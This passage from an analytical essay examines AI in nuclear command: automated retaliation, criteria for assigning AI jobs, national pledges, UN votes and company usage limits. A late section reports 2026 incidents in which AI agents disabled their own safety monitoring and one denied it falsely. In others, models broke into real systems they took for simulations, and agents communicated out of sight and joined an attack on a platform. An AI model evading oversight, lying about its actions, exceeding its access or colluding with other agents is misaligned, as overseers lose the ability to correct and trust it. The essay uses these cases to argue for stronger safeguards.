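| Pakistan | Less: 170 warheads and no missile submarines | Unclear | Untested |
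| North Korea | Least: about 60 warheads | A law that calls for automatic retaliation | Possibly good |

The United States fits this pattern best. It has not adopted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an automated nuclear response system, and the Air Force decided against flying its B-21 bomber without a crew. In 2016 the general in charge of the bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

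Russia has gone furthest towards automation, even though its arsenal is one of the two largest. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of its warning satellites at first planned to let operators judge the images alongside the computer, then removed that channel. They argued that highly qualified experts had written the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and might be emotional. The system now sets the threat level automatically, and an operator can only argue that a warning is mistaken. A launch still needs people, because missile crews receive permission only when codes arrive from at least two of the three briefcases that the president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff carry.

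Horowitz can explain Russia by arguing that confidence matters rather than the number of weapons, and Surikov's testimony supports this for the Soviet period. But the argument would be circular if analysts inferred that a state lacks confidence because it automates, since no state could then contradict the thesis. A fair test needs separate evidence of what leaders believe, which governments rarely publish.

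China is the hardest case for the thesis. Its ability to retaliate looks much less secure than America's, yet its leaders have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and as far as is known it has responded to its vulnerability by building more silos and improving its warning systems. One possible reason is that a leader who alone can order a launch does not want to share that power with a machine. AI Frontiers notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has that power. But Horowitz points out that autocrats also distrust their soldiers, which gives them a reason to want a machine that would not disobey. It is unclear which motive is stronger.

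Horowitz mentions Pakistan and North Korea only as states that might be more tempted to automate retaliation, so for Pakistan the thesis is an untested prediction. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The thesis would lead us to expect such a law from a state that fears a strike on its leader. But "automatic" need not mean that a machine would fire, since standing orders to officers would also satisfy the law.

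### Nuclear weapons without crews

Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo described earlier, raises a different question about control because it could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz reports disagreement about how close it is to deployment, though Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. O'Brien points out that it could hit ports and coastal cities but could not reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska, so it would do little to disable American command.

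An uncrewed weapon does not have to decide for itself when to attack. If a submarine crew launches Poseidon on orders from Moscow, people have made the decision, just as they do with a missile. The danger is greater if Poseidon waits underwater for months. It would then have to come near the surface to receive orders, which would make it easier to find, or carry a rule for acting without them, which would make it an automated retaliation system like Dead Hand, on a smaller scale.

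Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, perhaps after 2040. Horowitz sees a possible benefit for states with few weapons, because uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months are harder to destroy than ones that keep returning to base. But they would have no crew to question a strange order or notice a fault. To use them, a state would have to trust its software and radio links more than its crews, and most armed forces do not.

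### Other ways to guarantee retaliation

A state that fears losing its leaders can give launch authority to more people. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it in various circumstances. Suppose an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of killing any one person with that authority. If four people in separate places hold it, and their fates are independent, the chance of killing all four is 24 per cent. But delegation also raises the risk that someone fires without good reason. If each of the four has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk is about four in 10,000.

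Conditions on the delegation can reduce that risk. The four might have authority only after confirmed nuclear explosions and a complete loss of contact with the president. By most accounts, Perimeter works much like this, with machines checking the conditions, so it is closer to delegation than to a doomsday machine.

If the attack is a false alarm, a surviving colonel who decides at that point whether to fire could be the last chance to stop a war. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, doubts that it matters much whether a computer or a colonel decides, since things would already have gone terribly wrong, and he may be right if the attack is real. Suppose such officers would refuse to fire in 20 per cent of real attacks and 90 per cent of false alarms. In the example of the state with 400 warheads, the average retaliation would fall from 97 warheads to about 78, while nine in ten accidental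 launches would be prevented. Few attackers who would be deterred by 97 warheads would accept 78.

Better communications would reduce the need for either delegation or automation. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, back-up networks and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which would give a president extra hours to decide. He would also consider sending American submarines to sea with sealed letters like the British ones. These measures would let leaders wait until they knew what had happened, though they would not save missiles in silos.

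Waiting to retaliate works best for a state with weapons that can survive for days. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths before responding, and perhaps the loss of the government. Automated retaliation would not prevent those deaths, because the enemy's missiles would already be in the air. It could only make the response faster, and a submarine that fires a day later can still do the damage that was supposed to deter the attack.

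## Which jobs in nuclear command AI should and should not do

Hardly anyone proposes letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Most proposals would give it other jobs in nuclear command, from repairing equipment to drafting a president's options. In 2026 the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They added that the Pentagon was still bringing AI into cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Governments therefore have some time to decide which jobs suit AI before the software is installed.

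### Five tests for a job

- **Reversibility:** can people undo the result of a mistake? A bomber crew can switch off its engines, but nobody can recall a missile.
- **Independence:** would another sensor or record, processed by different software, expose the mistake?
- **Time:** does the software save people more time than they need to check it?
- **Verifiability:** can engineers measure how often it is wrong before it enters service, and can officers check its output while using it?
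- **Rivals' confidence:** would a rival who learned of the software have more reason to fear a disarming strike or an accidental launch?

A low error rate is not enough to justify giving AI a job in which a mistake is irreversible. A maintenance program might make 100 mistakes a year and still do little harm if mechanics catch 99 of them. A launch program that started one mistaken nuclear war every 10,000 years would make far fewer mistakes, but if each war killed 100 million people, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. No test could confirm an error rate that low.

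The table applies the tests to the main jobs.

| Job | A serious mistake | Time to catch it | Suitable role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The same fault goes unnoticed in many missiles | Usually days or weeks | Recommend repairs and inspections |
| Cybersecurity | The software cuts off a command post | Seconds to hours | Detect intrusions, and isolate only non-essential computers by itself |
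| Message routing | A launch or stop order arrives late | Minutes | Choose routes, with no power to write or change orders |
| Sensor processing | A filter hides a missile or reports one that isn't there | Minutes | Sort and flag, with the original readings still visible |
| Attack assessment | The president hears that a false attack is real | Minutes at most | Show what each sensor's evidence implies |
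| Option planning | The best option is missing | Months in peacetime, minutes in an attack | Draft and criticise plans in peacetime |
| Launch decision | Accidental nuclear war | None once missiles fly | None |
| Interceptor release | A rival mistakes the interceptor for an attack | Seconds to minutes | Varies with the phase of flight |

### Maintenance, cybersecurity and messages

AI already does some of the supporting work. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of AI in simulations that help keep American warheads safe and reliable, and cites signs that AI has helped India manufacture missiles. Shanahan also thinks AI can add clear value to warhead safety and scientific research with little risk.

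The main danger in maintenance is a mistake that affects every missile of one type. If a program wrongly approved a faulty part, it could reduce a state's usable arsenal without anyone noticing. Mechanics can guard against this by inspecting a random sample of the missiles the program has passed. If one missile in ten had the fault, checking 30 would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty missile.

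Cybersecurity software has to act quickly, since an intruder can do damage within seconds. But disconnecting a computer that carries launch orders could block those orders, and an attacker might even fake an intrusion to provoke the shutdown. A reasonable rule would let AI isolate an office computer immediately but require an officer's approval before it cuts any link that carries warnings or orders.

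AI could help route messages around damaged equipment, but it is simpler to send each order by several independent routes. If three routes each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, an order sent by all three has less than a 1 per cent chance of not arriving. AI routing helps most when there is too little capacity to send every message by every route. The codes that show an order is genuine should stay outside the routing software, so that a routing mistake cannot create an order, though it could still delay one.

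### Warning and attack assessment

Companies and military offices have proposed AI for almost every step of missile warning. Sorting sensor data is one of the better uses, because crews can compare the software's result with the original readings and with a second type of sensor. This use passes the independence test only if the satellite and radar results remain separate.

Judging whether an attack is under way is harder to delegate to AI because, as Agahi noted, it depends on political context. Making the judgment faster does not always help, either. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Radar and infrared sensors cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries, so faster software would only produce a faster guess,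 even though such a short deadline makes automation very tempting. Pakistan would gain more from forces and command posts that could survive the impact, which would give officers time to find out what had happened.

Some of the American interest concerns the "left of launch" plans described earlier. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict when an enemy will launch a nuclear weapon and systems that could disable the weapon first. No missile sensor can confirm such a prediction, so it should prompt only a closer look or a call to the other government.

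### Options and launch orders

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive computer-generated lists of responses that leave out more creative ones.

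Peacetime is the best time to use AI in planning, because staff can spend weeks looking for missing options and asking other experts to challenge the software's assumptions. During an attack, it would be safer for the software only to retrieve plans that people have already approved, and to list waiting and asking for more information as options alongside them.

The decision to launch fails almost every test for giving a job to AI. A mistake would be irreversible, and engineers could not show that mistakes would be rare enough. A machine could respond faster, but only by removing the person who might recognise a false alarm. Most accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliatory system, say it leaves this decision to people. Automated equipment can still transmit an order after a person has given it.

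Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak could, for example, prevent planning software from sending anything to the computers that control missiles. Su and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of a shutdown mechanism from the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

A shutdown mechanism suits launch software much better than warning software. If officers switch off software connected to the launch system, the missiles stay in their silos. If they switch off warning software during a crisis, they may miss an attack, or their leaders may see blank screens and assume that one is under way. Warning software therefore needs a separate backup that crews practise using.

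### Interceptors

A system that controls nuclear weapons is usually safer if it does nothing when in doubt. Interceptors need different rules, because failing to fire can also be disastrous: it may let a warhead land on a city.

Suppose one warhead landing causes 1,000 units of harm, and a mistaken shot that destroys a foreign satellite causes one unit. If an interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, firing is worthwhile when the target has more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being a warhead. If a mistaken shot also has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear attack 100 times as harmful as a single warhead, that threshold rises to about 65 per cent. The right threshold depends mostly on how a rival would react, which engineers cannot measure.

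A rival could easily misread the launch of a ground-based interceptor. The interceptor rises on a large rocket, and a foreign warning satellite would detect a bright plume leaving the United States. In a crisis, the crew monitoring the satellite might have only minutes to decide what had been launched.

The American rules reflect this difference between weapons. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su and colleagues consider this less strict than the standard for nuclear weapons. The directive leaves room for a commander to approve a firing rule in advance instead of approving each shot.

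Midcourse defence leaves commanders time to approve each shot, but boost-phase defence may have to rely on a rule that authorises shots in advance. Commanders could limit the rule to certain launch sites, such as North Korea's, and have it expire after a few hours unless they renew it. They could also require the kill vehicle to steer away if later data showed a mistake.

Advance notice of launches would help too. If other countries launched 300 rockets a year and the software misclassified one in 1,000 as an attack, it would fire by mistake about once every three years. If notices let it identify 90 per cent of those rockets as harmless, it would fire by mistake about once every 33 years. An enemy could disguise an attack as an announced launch, so the system should require more evidence before firing in response to an announced rocket, rather than ignore the rocket completely.

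### What "human in the loop" leaves out

A person is "in the loop" if a machine cannot act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the machine can act by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Su and colleagues found that governments had not agreed on what these terms or "human control" mean for nuclear weapons.

Neither term describes what the person gets to see. If software sorts 1,000 objects and shows an officer the ten most suspicious, the officer is in the loop for those ten, but the software has already dismissed the other 990. Errors can also accumulate as information passes from the sensor to the president. If each of five programs removed or distorted 2 per cent of the important facts, nearly 10 per cent would not reach the president intact, even if a person approved every step. Automation bias makes people less likely to notice these errors.

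Some of that software may be outside the nuclear system, such as a language model used to help write an ordinary intelligence report. Shanahan recommends that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This safeguard would be easy to adopt, and a president would at least know what to ask about. But it would not help much in a seven-minute deliberation unless the staff had already checked the model's claims.

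The word "decision" can be just as ambiguous. In India, only the political council can authorise nuclear use, and a separate executive council advises it. A promise that people will make the decision clearly covers the political council, but AI could still write most of the executive council's advice. Countries also define the command system differently. According to Su and colleagues, the American term NC3 includes warning, planning and decision-making, whereas the Chinese term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. The two governments could both promise human control over "NC3" and mean quite different things.

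### What governments have promised

The table gives the main statements by nuclear-armed states, as quoted in Shanahan, Su and colleagues, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Date | Who | Wording | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
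| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States, in a UN working paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Does not mention AI or list the actions |
| October 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | A later administration can change it |
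| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaves out warning and advice |
| December 2024 | Commander of Russia's missile forces | Replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical" | An interview, with no promise about the future |
| 19 October 2026 | India, at the UN | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Leaves out warning and advice |

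The American sentence of 2022 is the most demanding, because the word "informing" extends it to warning and advice. The word "terminate" also matters, because software that delayed an order to stop a war could be as dangerous as software that started one. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed such a pledge at the White House in mid-2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because the officials were arguing about issues they considered more important.

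The 2024 statement with China is much narrower. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence, but says "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement has no definitions, inspections or penalties.

In the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The act also mentions checking that orders are genuine. The provision is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have denied funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not pass.

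These commitments still matter in late 2026, but they rest heavily on the Biden administration's documents. General Cotton's 2025 testimony shows that the principle survived the change of president, at least within Strategic Command. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the broad consensus on human judgement was the best safeguard for now, but that nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on how to apply or enforce it.

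Some officials from states without nuclear weapons have also objected to the pledges. The United States had wanted to include a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions in its 2023 declaration on military AI, which it invited other governments to endorse. Su and colleagues report that the sentence was removed after these officials questioned it. The officials privately worried that it might make a nuclear attack seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it.

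### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that China abstained.

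The UN General Assembly resolution demanded human control and oversight of entire command systems, not only the decision to fire. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". France and Britain had already accepted a similar principle, so they may have objected to the breadth of the text or to its passages on eliminating nuclear weapons. The six governments' votes against the resolution do not show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons.

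The United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI that month, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution nevertheless led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first on military AI under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

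In November 2026, talks on autonomous weapons ended with a promise to discuss new rules for another two years. About 100 countries had backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) notes that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The states that most strongly support binding rules have no nuclear command systems to apply them to.

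### What AI companies allow

Armed forces buy much of their most capable AI from private companies, which can limit by contract how it is used. The nuclear work that Su and colleagues describe is mostly protective. OpenAI's work at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, includes efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that detects potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology.

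In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might be important for defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not dictate military operations. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

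The argument was partly about missile defence. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. In the Pentagon's account, Amodei replied that officials could call the company to work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

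OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Its published terms bar the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that require human approval. These terms should cover a decision to launch nuclear weapons, but they do not bar a model from summarising warnings or drafting options.

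Each side in the Anthropic dispute had a reasonable concern. A missile defence with only minutes to act cannot wait for a company's permission, and a company that could withdraw its software during a crisis would be a weak point. But "all lawful purposes" is a poor safeguard when the law barely covers AI in nuclear warning and advice. The practical answer is to agree on the permitted jobs before installing the software. Even then, a contract covers only one company's models, and a government can buy others or build its own.

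### What the 2026 agent incidents imply

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions. None involved nuclear weapons, but three of the failures would matter in a command system.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. An agent protecting a nuclear network could make the same mistake while trying to finish an ordinary repair.

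Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In 1979, NORAD's crews faced the opposite problem when a simulated attack appeared on their live screens. Military exercises often imitate real operations closely, so an AI agent with access to live equipment could do serious harm if it confused the two.

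METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Having several agents check one another's work would therefore be a weak safeguard in nuclear command unless engineers could show that the agents were really separate.

How often these failures occurred does not show how often they would occur in nuclear command. The agents were mostly given open-ended tasks, often in cybersecurity tests where the goal was to break into systems. Nuclear networks have launch codes, physical barriers and crews, and a classifier that only scores radar tracks cannot log in to another computer or rewrite its own permissions.

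The incidents are most relevant to cybersecurity, where the Pentagon is already introducing AI, and to any planning agent with access to other systems. Written instructions are not enough for either. Engineers should remove the agent's ability to reach launch equipment, keep its monitoring on computers it cannot change, and practise shutting it down. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to stop an agent planning repairs, but it would use up most of the time available to a boost-phase interceptor.

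### Promises that rivals can check

Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce suspicion between rivals without necessarily limiting their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. In Rome in July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts urged governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on how they use AI in such operations, with independent audits.

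Audits of this kind would be hard to arrange between rivals. An inspector could watch two officers turn launch keys but could not tell which software produced the warning that persuaded the president to order a launch. Showing the code to a rival would reveal its weaknesses, and engineers could change it after the inspector left. Domestic auditors with security clearances could examine more, but a rival would have to trust their conclusions.

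Measures that work without inspecting code are more promising. Su and colleagues suggest adapting crisis hotlines to deal with AI incidents, particularly between India and Pakistan. Such a hotline would have been useful in May 2025, when deepfakes circulated during their conflict and Indian missiles hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Either side could have asked whether a video was genuine without trusting the other's software, though it would still have had to judge whether the answer was honest.

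Governments could also agree on how AI-guided forces behave near nuclear forces. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea as a model. Similar rules could keep underwater drones a minimum distance from missile submarines, or forbid drone attacks on warning radars. Some violations would be visible, but a drone that followed a submarine quietly enough might never be detected.

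Another useful step would be to ban nuclear weapons that can choose to attack on their own. Su and colleagues think no such weapon is in operation yet, so states would not have to give one up. They suggest the ban might need to cover every uncrewed aircraft or vessel that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise call a nuclear drone conventional. A ban that wide would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for the vehicle instead of its software. It would also be harder to negotiate, because armed forces want uncrewed vehicles for many conventional jobs and Russia has already invested heavily in Poseidon.
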